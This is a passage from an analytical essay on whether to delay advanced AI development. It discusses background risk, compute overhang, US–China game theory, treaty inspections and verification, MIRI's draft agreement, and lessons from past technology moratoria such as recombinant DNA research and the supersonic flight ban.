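The answer may also depend on how governments respond. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that if a government weighs safety against consumption correctly and has already begun to restrain risky technology, going slightly faster can lower the total risk even when the hazard rate rises with the square of speed. Faster progress makes each year more dangerous, so the government imposes stricter precautions, and one precaution can cover many experiments. For instance, monitoring sewage for new viruses protects against every laboratory at once, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates the savings from shared precautions. For AI, a system that watches all of a company's models might work like the sewage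 monitoring, but somebody still has to test each new model separately.

### How low the background risk is

Estimates of background risk differ widely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose 0.1 percent a year to match a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) draws on the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century. That is a hundred times lower than Stern's figure, although it covers only one danger. If the hazard rate rises with the square of speed, the year's progress in the example is best spread over about 14 years at the higher figure and about 140 years at the lower one.

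The same essay estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would cut the risk from AI by about 1 percent, while adding 0.0001 percent of risk from natural disasters such as asteroids. It argues that including nuclear war and climate change wouldn't change the conclusion. But the comparison leaves out engineered pandemics, which may be the danger advanced AI could do most to prevent or cause. It also counts only existential catastrophes, so it excludes a nuclear war that killed half a billion people but from which civilization recovered. Such a war would matter a great deal to anyone who counts the lives of people now alive.

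The biggest state risk during a pause might come from AI itself, because the existing models would stay in use. In Gan's scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, pausing at the first model able to automate software engineering adds a hazard of nearly 0.03 over a year, about thirty times Stern's figure. The hazard would be higher for a more capable model.

Bostrom also thinks the world could become more dangerous as AI approaches human ability, for example through the spread of biological weapons or growing tension between governments. In one of his models, people's annual chance of dying doubles during this period, and he calls that assumption fairly modest. He concludes that a pause at that point should be short and have a clear purpose. A supporter of delay could reply that governments can lower these risks directly, by restricting who may use existing AI models or by screening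 orders for synthetic DNA. This reply is reasonable, but it adds a task to the delay that somebody has to carry out.

### Whether the danger is temporary

Background risk is a reason not to wait only if the new technology would reduce that risk, so anyone who argues for speed on this basis is assuming that it would. If nuclear war would be just as likely with superintelligence as without it, then building superintelligence sooner wouldn't protect anyone from nuclear war.

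Carl Sagan famously called this idea the "time of perils." It holds that humanity is now powerful enough to destroy itself but will later become much safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who complained in 2022 that people had mostly asserted the hypothesis without defending it well. They partly agree, writing that if technology has made the world more dangerous so far, it may seem naive to hope that more technology will reverse the trend.

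Many supporters of delay need the hypothesis just as much. Bostrom's early argument that one percentage point of safety is worth a delay of ten million years assumes a future that lasts billions of years. If the hazard rate instead stayed at 0.1 percent a year forever, with or without AI, civilization would last another thousand years on average. Raising the chance of getting through the arrival of AI from 90 to 91 percent would then be worth a delay of about eleven years.

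Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend the hypothesis by arguing that societies accept less risk as they grow richer. Poor societies accept dangerous technologies because they badly need what the technologies produce. Richer people care less about extra consumption, as in Jones's model, so they give up more of it for safety. Risk would then rise at first and fall later. Economists call a curve of this shape a Kuznets curve, and some believe that pollution follows one as countries develop.

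In the model, the hazard rate falls fast enough to give civilization a chance of lasting indefinitely only if each doubling of consumption is worth less than the one before. The paper cites economic studies that support this condition. Risk peaks about 25 years from now in the simulation, but this date is not a forecast, because the numbers were chosen partly to make the curve easy to see.

The model shows that a time of perils is possible, but not that people are living in one. It assumes that society can always reduce the danger by spending enough of its extra output on safety, and that governments set policy well. Yet Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite other researchers who argue that real spending on these risks is far from the best level. The AI industry is another reason to doubt that policy is set well, since a company that cuts corners gets the profit while everyone shares the danger.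 Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that slowing technology could lower total risk if policy failed badly enough for long enough, which is close to what many supporters of delay believe is happening. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell added that the invention of new goods can weaken or even reverse the link between wealth and safety. If there is always something new worth buying, people may not become more willing to give up consumption for safety as they get richer.

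*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a different result by assuming that transformative AI runs the world and does nothing to reduce existential risk. In that world, faster growth raises the hazard rate, and if the value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer, society should tolerate very little risk however fast the economy grows. The same falling value of consumption makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner optimistic, because in their model people remain in charge and can spend their wealth on protection. The disagreement is therefore largely about who controls the future economy.

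The comparison also depends on how far ahead one looks. A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* suggested that if risk is low today but would rise very high before falling, halting might be better than continuing. In the basic model, that is wrong over an infinite future, because even a low risk eventually leads to catastrophe if it never falls. But at a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, the catastrophe would take about 100,000 years to happen, on average. Someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries could sensibly prefer a long halt, if one were possible.

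### Overhang

Even if the world stays safe during a delay, it may be less safe afterward if unused computing power and other inputs have built up (an "overhang"). Bostrom lists this as one way an AI pause could backfire.

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof explains how this could happen after a six-month stop to the largest training runs. During the stop, manufacturers keep improving chips and companies keep building data centers, so a training run of any given size gets cheaper. Researchers also keep improving the algorithms. A ban on large training runs doesn't prevent this, since the final run uses only about a tenth of the computing power that goes into AI research and development. When the stop ends, a company can do a much larger run for the same money and get more capability from each unit of computing power. This makes the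 investment more attractive, so companies also spend more. For a while, AI improves faster than it would have without the stop.

There is fairly good evidence that inputs would accumulate during a pause. Gan cites a finding that the computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that better algorithms multiply the effect of a given amount of computing power by about 3.5 each year. If both trends continued through a one-year pause, the first big training run afterward would have about fourteen times the effective computing power of the last run before the pause.

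Growth in computing power and progress in algorithms might both slow during a pause. Computing power has grown partly because companies kept spending more, and investors may not pay for data centers that nobody is allowed to use for training. Algorithmic progress is harder to slow. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much computing power past innovations had needed and concluded that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But "Forecasting AI Time Horizon" treats computing power for experiments as the main input to better algorithms, which suggests that a strict enough limit on research would leave a smaller overhang. The evidence that inputs would build up during a pause is much stronger than the evidence that AI would then advance suddenly, because developers have never resumed work after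 an industry-wide pause.

Supporters of delay reply that AI would still take longer to reach a dangerous level, and felipecalerof agrees that progress doesn't fully catch up after a pause. In Gan's equations, going from AI that automates software engineering to AI that dominates the top human experts at nearly every mental task takes 18 months at full speed. If a company pauses for a year at the start while its computing power continues to double every six months, it reaches the second level after about 23 months. The pause therefore delays that level by only about five months, and the progress after the pause takes about 11 months instead of 18.

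Whether this is a good trade depends on when safety researchers learn most. They gain five months if they can learn as much from the weaker models at the start of the climb as from the stronger ones that follow, but they lose seven months if they need to study the stronger ones. Belrose's objection that a pause deprives researchers of the systems they need to study is therefore stronger when there is an overhang.

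The jump could also be dangerous in itself. In the worked example, if two years' worth of progress remain and the hazard rate rises with the square of speed, the total risk at full speed is 0.42. If developers pause for a year and then rush through the remaining progress in a year and a half, the total is 0.56. The year of waiting would have to cut the step risk by about 26 percent to break even. If they instead spread the same progress evenly over those two and a half years, the total is about 0.35, even if they learn nothing. So if haste is dangerous, spreading out the work can be much safer than a moratorium that delays the result by the same amount.

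If the hazard rate rises only in proportion to speed, a rush after a pause adds no step risk and shortens the time exposed to state risk. In Gan's model, which makes this assumption, an early pause can lower the total risk even if nobody learns anything from it. A critic of delay therefore can't consistently say both that slower progress makes no advance safer and that a burst of progress after a pause would be especially dangerous. Supporters of delay who believe that haste causes accidents have to worry about overhang, because the burst of progress after a pause would be hasty too.

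Some policies could keep an overhang small. Felipecalerof recommends a gradually rising cap on the computing power that companies use for research, kept in place throughout the stage when preparation helps most, before AI becomes seriously dangerous. This would reduce the overhang and also slow algorithmic progress. Slowing the growth of computing power itself can have a lasting effect. "Forecasting AI Time Horizon" gives an illustrative forecast in which slower growth delays the arrival of AI that can complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. The forecast assumes that AI doesn't start improving its own software fast enough to make up for the missing chips. Halting the construction of chip factories would go further, but it would greatly harm the rest of the economy.

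A long delay also gets harder to enforce as an overhang grows, because the forbidden step becomes cheaper for everyone and would give a bigger jump to whoever takes it first. In one model of a pause that both sides obey, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates that two years of pausing cuts the time a rival would need to catch up with the leader from 12 months to less than 6.

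## Checking whether the delay can be kept while rivals exist

Stopping work on a dangerous technology in one country doesn't stop it elsewhere. Arguments for delay therefore assume that rivals will wait too, or at least that they won't catch up before the delay has achieved its purpose.

### A leader that stops alone

If a leader stops developing a technology, it can delay that technology by itself only until its rival catches up. After that, the rival determines how fast the technology advances.

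The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, estimates that America leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from American work, and a halt would leave Chinese companies with nothing new to copy. They train their models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation, and use algorithms that Americans discovered.

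Both figures are judgments, and together they assume a great deal of copying. Gan works out how much in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Suppose the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, while copying closes a fixed fraction of whatever gap remains. Then:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If the lead is six months and catching up takes twelve, copying must account for about 80 percent of the follower's progress. For the same twelve-month catch-up, the share is 94 percent with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead. A follower that copied nothing and kept pace through its own research would close a six-month gap in six months. MIRI also estimates that an American pause would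 gain six months.

Preventing theft and distillation would therefore lengthen the time available. In Gan's fuller model, where research speeds up as AI improves, halving the rate of copying raises the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15.

The benefit of a pause that long depends on what happens when it ends. Gan's simulations use the AI Futures Project's pessimistic guesses about risk, and they give an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if two countries race at full speed. If the leader pauses for twelve months and spends the time on safety research, the risk falls to 29 percent. But these figures rest on the assumption that the first country to reach the most advanced level somehow ends the danger from the other country's project. If both projects run to completion, the pause lowers the risk only from 99 percent to 94 percent. Someone who wants the leader to pause alone is therefore also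 assuming that the leader could later stop its rival or make the rival's AI safe.

Slowing down can backfire. Gan tests a rule that limits the leader's risk each month. It reduces the danger from the leader's own project but raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. The rule slows the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous, and the follower, which takes fewer precautions, then catches up.

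The AI Futures Project favors pacing by the United States alone if China won't join. American companies could speed up again if China were about to overtake them, and China might choose to follow their example. American companies also can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so if they race, China could get each advance soon after they make it. Slowing down while improving security might even leave the United States with a larger lead. This is a good reason to improve security first, but the AI Futures Project expects pacing by one country to gain at most about a year. That might be enough for the lower end of Amodei's "extra year or two," but not for the ten years in *AI 2040*.

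### When both rivals would rather wait

A longer delay needs the rival's cooperation. Many people see this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both waited, but each does better by going ahead whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that the situation may be easier than that, drawing on Katja Grace's essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (AI Impacts).

In Carlsmith's example, a country expects a 50 percent chance of extinction if it rushes and builds superintelligence first, and a 60 percent chance if its rival does. If neither rushes, the chance is 10 percent. Suppose that a country values a surviving world at 100 under its own leadership, 40 under its rival's, and 70 if neither dominates, and that it values extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows country A's payoff for each combination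 of choices. Country B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| Stag hunt | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 63 | 16 |
| A rushes | 50 | 33 |

A does better to wait if B waits, and to rush if B rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Neither country wants to break an agreement that it expects the other to keep, but each needs some confidence that the other will keep it. With these payoffs, A should wait only if it thinks B is at least 57 percent likely to wait.

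Now suppose that waiting produces less safety, so that the chance of extinction when neither country rushes is 40 percent instead of 10 percent.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 42 | 16 |
| A rushes | 50 | 33 |

Both countries still prefer waiting together to rushing together, but A now does better by rushing, whatever B does. Only a penalty, or a good enough chance of getting caught, would keep an agreement in place. The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma once waiting together leaves a risk above about 29 percent. The compliance premise depends partly on the premise about future capability, because rivals have less reason to cheat on a delay that makes the technology much safer.

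Whether each side should wait also depends on how much it fears losing. If A valued a world led by B at 0 instead of 40, and the first table's other assumptions stayed the same, the game would still be a stag hunt. But A should then wait only if it thought B was at least 66 percent likely to wait, up from 57 percent.

Some governments may not be playing either game. Carlsmith points out that a government that doesn't believe in the danger would rush regardless, and wouldn't want an agreement even if it were sure everyone would obey it. President Trump's remark that people were "bringing up things that won't happen" suggests that he may think this way. Carlsmith also warns that in a stag hunt, insisting that the other side is bound to cheat can lead it to cheat.

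### Why an agreement may run out of time

Gan assumes the harder case, a prisoner's dilemma, and asks how long inspections could sustain an agreement. Two countries, one six months behind the other, stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Either can secretly resume development. If inspectors discover this in time, the other country resumes too and the race restarts. If they don't, the country that cheated gains the advantage.

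The time available to discover cheating shrinks because both countries keep accumulating chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that this doubles the speed of research each year. Although the leader's visible advantage would stay the same throughout, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two.

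With less time to catch a cheat, the countries need more inspections. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1.0 and successful cheating is worth 3.2. A 32 percent chance of getting caught is therefore enough to make cheating worth less than keeping the agreement. This is a low standard for a technology that might kill everyone, since a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on inspections, which is what it gains by avoiding the race. At the cost Gan assumes, the necessary inspections exceed that limit once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

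| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | At least 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It can't start |
| A country needs two months to resume work after discovering a cheat | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Inspectors verify that both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
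| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | It can't start |

The dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections without evidence. In the model, the follower also wins as soon as it passes the leader's frozen position. But in the same simulation, a leader that ignored the cheating and waited out the planned 36 months would still finish first, because its research is much faster. Cheating would then gain the follower little, unless a temporary lead were valuable in itself.

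The threat to resume must also be believable. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's much higher risk estimates, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by entering a race that would probably end in catastrophe. The threat therefore does not deter cheating until safety research has made a race less deadly. Under these estimates, the agreement can hold only between month 6.1 and month 10.4.

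A growing stock of chips would make cheating quicker whatever the payoffs are. Governments could remove this problem by freezing the stock as well, since in Gan's model the catch-up time falls only because research capacity grows. Gan describes *AI 2040* as including a five-year pause from 2035, which is far longer than any time in the table. A pause that long would need such a freeze, or much cheaper inspections than Gan assumes.

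### What inspectors can see

Computing power is fairly easy to monitor, since inspectors can count chips and visit facilities. Carlsmith notes that the most advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, including the Dutch manufacturer ASML, which makes the machines that print them, and TSMC in Taiwan, which uses those machines. Training a leading model also takes a large data center that uses a lot of electricity.

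Better algorithms are much harder to detect, because they may exist only in researchers' heads and on a few computers. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might be slower during a pause, or faster if AI systems did the research.

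Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a government could enforce a ban on such research at home. He is much less optimistic about a ban between rivals, noting that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program for years after agreeing to a treaty that banned it. He thinks a large coalition could prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

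An agreement that only stops development may be simpler to run than one that can also approve further development. Within one country, a company can show its safety evidence to a regulator that doesn't compete with it, as aircraft manufacturers do. Rival countries have no regulator that both trust. If the United States wanted permission to train a stronger model, it might have to show its most valuable algorithms to an international body with Chinese staff, and it would expect those algorithms to leak. Any secret project could then use them, so each approval might shorten how long the agreement could last.

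Governments could avoid this by publishing all AI research, as *AI 2040* recommends, but the leading country would have to give away its advantage in algorithms. They could instead agree on a complete stop with no procedure for approvals. Carlsmith thinks this would be a serious mistake, and it would also be much harder to defend the premise that the delay will end. He also suggests that AI systems might examine the evidence without revealing it, though nobody has shown that rivals would trust them.

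### Making promises believable

Inspectors can report what a country is doing now, but its rivals also care about what it would do if it won. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. "Restraint" here means this promise, not a pause in development, but the promise still matters for a pause because a country that fears defeat less has less reason to cheat. In the payoff tables, the promise would raise the value that B places on a world led by A.

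They describe two ways to make such a promise credible. A country can send costly signals, for example by making a public commitment that would damage its reputation if broken. Or it can offer what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that make it difficult or impossible to break the promise.

Costly signals have two problems. A penalty that seems large today may look trivial to a country about to gain overwhelming power, so an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained and wait. Even a sincere promise also may not bind the next president. Both problems apply equally to a promise to keep a pause, which suggests that negotiators should rely more on physical limits, such as chip restrictions, than on declarations.

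Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which rivals are unsure whether AI can give anyone such power or whether the United States would abuse it. A promise then only has to reduce their fear enough to keep them from doing something drastic.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's November 2025 draft is the most complete attempt to write down what would make rivals wait. It starts with a wider coalition led by the United States and China, because a pause by those two alone would probably last only a couple of years before another country caught up.

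The draft prohibits training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs above 10^22 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the draft would ban AI training at a scale developers had already reached. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips using sales records, electricity use and informers.

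MIRI's proposal would also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable, because limits on training wouldn't last without such a ban. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after four years a permitted training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 today. If this continued, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. MIRI thinks the ban would be enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them.

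In a separate post on countries that refuse to join, MIRI relies mainly on denying them chips. Members would get access to the coalition's computers for approved uses, while nonmembers would face sanctions and bans on their AI services. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralize its chip clusters, and the coalition could still act against it after it left if it raced toward superintelligence. It is hard to imagine the United States or China submitting to this after deciding to withdraw. The plan for nonmembers is much more convincing, because nearly all of them depend on one or both of those countries for chips and trade.

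MIRI thought the 2025 draft would work technically if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that a delay in adopting it could undermine it. The draft mainly controls the training of new models. Once existing models can do a large share of AI research, governments would also have to control how people use them, which would be more intrusive. Evidence on automated research that Fist and colleagues collected in August 2026 suggests this point may be close, so the draft probably needs tightening already.

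### What enforcement would cost

MIRI admits that its agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, impose losses on industry and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. The larger worry is that governments might misuse the powers they would need to enforce it.

Carlsmith writes that the surveillance needed to rule out secret research on algorithms quickly becomes "extremely scary in itself." MIRI replies that governments already restrict nuclear research and inspect nuclear plants, and that governments could limit abuse of the new powers by defining them narrowly and sharing control between countries. This reply is reasonable, but questioning thousands of programmers about their work intrudes more on ordinary life than inspecting reactors does.

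International enforcement could also concentrate power. A national regulator can approve aircraft without building any, but Carlsmith fears that without such a neutral body, rival countries would merge their AI work into a single project or leave enforcement to one dominant country. MIRI answers that going ahead is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could put one to ten people in control of the world. That answer applies only if somebody could control a superintelligence, which MIRI thinks is unlikely with present methods, so it should be most persuasive to people who are more hopeful about control than MIRI is.

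A pause might stop companies while secret or military projects continued. MIRI thinks that large secret government facilities probably didn't exist in 2025 but that governments may build them as they recognize what is at stake, so it favors starting early. Carlsmith adds that restraint could shift influence over AI from companies to governments, and perhaps especially to their militaries, which only some people would welcome.

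Delay could also help authoritarian states. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. An agreement could freeze every country in its present position, but if approving new models required sharing secrets, the countries that were behind would still gain. MIRI's methods may also work unevenly, since interviews and whistleblowers would probably reveal more in the United States than in China. But the AI Futures Project argues that racing helps China too, because China can copy or steal what American companies build.

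Enforcing a treaty by attacking data centers could start a war, especially if they belonged to a nuclear power. But a race could start one too. Patell and Guest warn that a country might strike first if it believed the United States was about to gain permanent dominance through AI. Comparing the two dangers requires judging which one the rival would fear more, and that may change as AI improves.

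### What China has said

China has neither agreed nor refused to slow down. On September 14, 2026, after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower development, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder the governance of AI. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) noted that Amodei had also described a Chinese advantage in AI as a threat to American security. The ministry may therefore have objected more to Amodei treating China as an opponent than to slowing down.

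Less than two weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the talks were due to take place by November. The name overstates the agreement, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese government's statement simply calls the talks an AI dialogue. According to the government statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither quoted statement mentions a slowdown. China afterward called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway," according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

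On December 8 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the country would agree to a coordinated slowdown. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, didn't answer yes or no. As 张 (2026) reported in *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？*, Mao called for timely measures to prevent a loss of control over AI and said China supports working toward a global framework through the United Nations and similar bodies.

These statements are consistent with a stag hunt, since a government that worries about losing control of AI has some reason to wait if others do. But they are weak evidence that China would accept the terms a long delay needs. China wants a broad international process, whereas MIRI would begin with a council of two countries and Amodei with the democracies. A Chinese offer to let foreign inspectors count chips in its data centers would be much stronger evidence, and so would an American offer to admit Chinese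 inspectors.

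## Checking whether the delay would end, from the record of past moratoria

If the United States and China kept an agreement to stop developing AI, hardly anyone else would be close enough to the frontier to make them start again. Supporters of a temporary delay therefore assume that the people running it will choose to end it, and that somebody will have used the time to make the project safer. Nobody has tried this with AI, but scientists and governments have halted other technologies. Some of those moratoria ended within a few years, and others have lasted for decades.

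### Six moratoria compared

The table covers six past moratoria. Gain-of-function research makes a virus more infectious or more deadly to study it. Germline editing changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting child and their descendants carry the change.

| Moratorium | Stated purpose | What people did in the meantime | How it ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
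| Certain recombinant DNA experiments, July 1974 to February 1975 | Assess the hazards or find a way to contain them | Planned and held an international conference | The conference replaced the halt with provisional safety rules | US guidelines in June 1976, looser ones from 1978, and approval of human insulin made by bacteria in 1982 |
| US funding for gain-of-function research on flu, SARS and MERS viruses, October 2014 to December 2017 | Weigh the risks and benefits and write a policy | Consultants analyzed the risks, and an advisory board recommended extra review | The government lifted it and began reviewing risky proposals one by one | Officials approved more flu experiments, and a presidential order halted funding again in May 2025 |
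| New genetically modified crops in the European Union, about October 1998 to May 2004 | Wait for rules on labeling and tracing | The EU passed a stricter approval law in 2001 and labeling and tracing laws in 2003 | The European Commission approved a sweet corn for import | Many approvals for import, almost none for growing |
| American, British and Soviet nuclear tests, November 1958 to September 1961 | Allow talks on a test ban | Diplomats argued over inspections | The Soviet Union resumed testing | A 1963 treaty banned all tests except underground ones |
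| Pregnancies from germline-edited embryos, from 2015 (some countries had older bans) | Settle whether it is safe and seek broad public agreement | Expert panels wrote reports, and a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, went ahead anyway in 2018 | It has not ended | China jailed He and tightened its law |
| Civil supersonic flight over American land, from 1973 | Protect people from sonic booms | Engineers learned to make the boom quieter | Regulators proposed a replacement in June 2026 | Final noise standards are due by mid-2027 |

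The halts on recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research and modified crops were meant to last until rules were written and ended after that happened, while the nuclear halt ended because one side broke it.

People used the time in all six cases, but they produced more rules than knowledge. During the gain-of-function pause, a consulting firm wrote an analysis of about a thousand pages comparing the risks of different experiments, but there was too little data on laboratory accidents to say how likely any experiment was to start a pandemic. The government ended the pause with a better way to review proposals but still didn't know how dangerous the research was, which may be one reason a later president halted the research again.

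The European halt on genetically modified crops ended for imports but, in practice, not for cultivation. In June 1999 five governments said they would block approvals until the EU had laws for labeling and tracing modified food. The EU passed those laws, and imports resumed. But many governments still opposed growing the crops, so labeling was probably never their only reason for the halt. In 2015 the EU gave each country the right to refuse cultivation. European farmers still grow only one modified crop commercially, a maize approved in 1998, before the halt began.

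An expiry date doesn't guarantee that a moratorium will end, as the American moratorium on germline editing shows. Since December 2015, a clause in the annual federal spending law has prevented the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The clause lapses after a year unless Congress renews it, and Congress has kept renewing it for about a decade. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, but the full committee put it back within weeks. The renewals may well be right, since editing can still make unintended changes to an embryo's genes.

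### How the recombinant DNA halt ended

The 1974 letter from Berg's group asked for an international meeting early the following year, which set a time for reconsidering the halt. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They replaced the halt with rules that required stronger containment for experiments that looked more dangerous, though a few experiments remained off limits. The least risky experiments required only ordinary good laboratory practice, while riskier ones required sealed cabinets and rooms with lower air pressure to keep germs from drifting out. The biologist Sydney Brenner also argued for using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

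The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed guidelines for the researchers it funded, and published them in June 1976. Meanwhile other scientists bred a strain of *E. coli* that needed special nutrients to stay alive.

The argument continued after the halt ended. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A panel of local residents, none of them experts on the subject, studied the question for months and recommended allowing the experiments with some extra precautions. The council agreed in February 1977.

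Most of the evidence that the danger was small came after the experiments had resumed. In one test, NIH researchers put the DNA of a virus that causes tumors in mice into bacteria, then exposed mice to the bacteria. The virus was far less infectious this way than in its natural form. Results like this helped persuade NIH to relax its guidelines. Biologists therefore learned very little about the danger by waiting, but the halt gave them time to agree on containment, which then let them learn from experiments without much risk.

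The moratorium on recombinant DNA research is the most encouraging precedent for a short AI moratorium, but two of its advantages may not carry over. Biologists could contain bacteria in a sealed room without understanding them, whereas nobody has an equally dependable way to contain a superintelligence. They could also start with weak organisms and tiny quantities. And because the hazard seems to have been small, nobody knows whether the Asilomar rules would have contained a dangerous organism.

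The halt was easier to end because the people who asked for it wanted to do the experiments. The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" are in a similar position, but not everyone who would have a say in an AI moratorium is.

### How the supersonic ban outlasted its reason

In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) arranged for military jets to make 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City in about six months. Roughly a quarter of surveyed residents said they could never learn to live with the booms. The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. In *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, Maharishi (2026) traces the ban to surveys in which the public complained about noise.

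But the FAA's rule against supersonic flight limited speed, and Werner (2026) explains in *FAA Wants To Legalize Supersonic Flight If Sonic Booms Stay Quiet Enough* that the problem was the power of the boom. The rule would therefore have applied to a supersonic aircraft that nobody on the ground could hear as much as to Concorde.

Aerodynamicists worked out decades ago that an aircraft's shape affects its sonic boom. NASA and its partners confirmed this in flight in 2003, when they reshaped the nose of an F-5 fighter and measurably softened its boom. By then, at the latest, the reason for the ban no longer applied to every possible supersonic aircraft. The FAA took another 23 years to propose a rule based on noise. *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft* (Rowe, 2026) reports that NASA has meanwhile been testing an aircraft that makes only a quiet "sonic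 thump."

Even the June 2026 proposal contained only interim standards. *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban* (Daleo, 2026) reports that a White House order gives the FAA until mid-2027 to finish the permanent ones. *Trump Administration Seeks To End 50-Year Ban on Supersonic Flights Over America* (Funk, 2026) relays the FAA's view that technology has eliminated the booms. That slightly overstates the case, because a thump is still a noise and a badly designed aircraft would still boom. The original concern about noise still justifies keeping loud aircraft away from towns, but it no longer justifies a ban on quiet ones.

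The US ban on supersonic flight over land also discouraged the work that could have ended it. Manufacturers had little reason to develop a quiet supersonic airliner that they couldn't sell for flights across the country, so progress depended heavily on government research. Michael Grubb made a similar point about clean energy.

Still, the FAA's ban on supersonic flight over land doesn't fully explain the absence of supersonic airliners. Concorde was free to fly at full speed over the ocean, and only two airlines ever bought it. If more people had wanted to fly supersonic, the FAA would probably have come under pressure to lift the ban much earlier. AI has far more customers and richer backers, so officials would find it harder to leave a ban on AI in place out of habit.

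An AI treaty could repeat past moratoria's mistake of limiting the wrong thing. MIRI's draft treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, because operations are easier to measure than danger. If researchers discovered how to train a large model safely, the treaty would still forbid that training until its members agreed to change the limit.

### How much six cases can show

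Three of the six moratoria ended after someone finished the work that the delay made time for. Even if the six were a random sample, the share among all moratoria could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent. But these six are well known, partly because the technologies mattered later or the disputes were loud, so they aren't a random sample.

Any such list also leaves out delays that nobody declared, such as the slow approval of Golden Rice. English investors are said to have avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Since no such law existed, nobody could end that delay by repealing it.

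Abandoned technologies are especially easy to miss. People remember the weapons that governments built and the treaties they broke, but there may be little or no record of a weapon that nobody built. Countries started or considered somewhere between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never carried out. Later observers may also conclude that an abandoned technology would never have worked, and so not count the decision to give it up as restraint.

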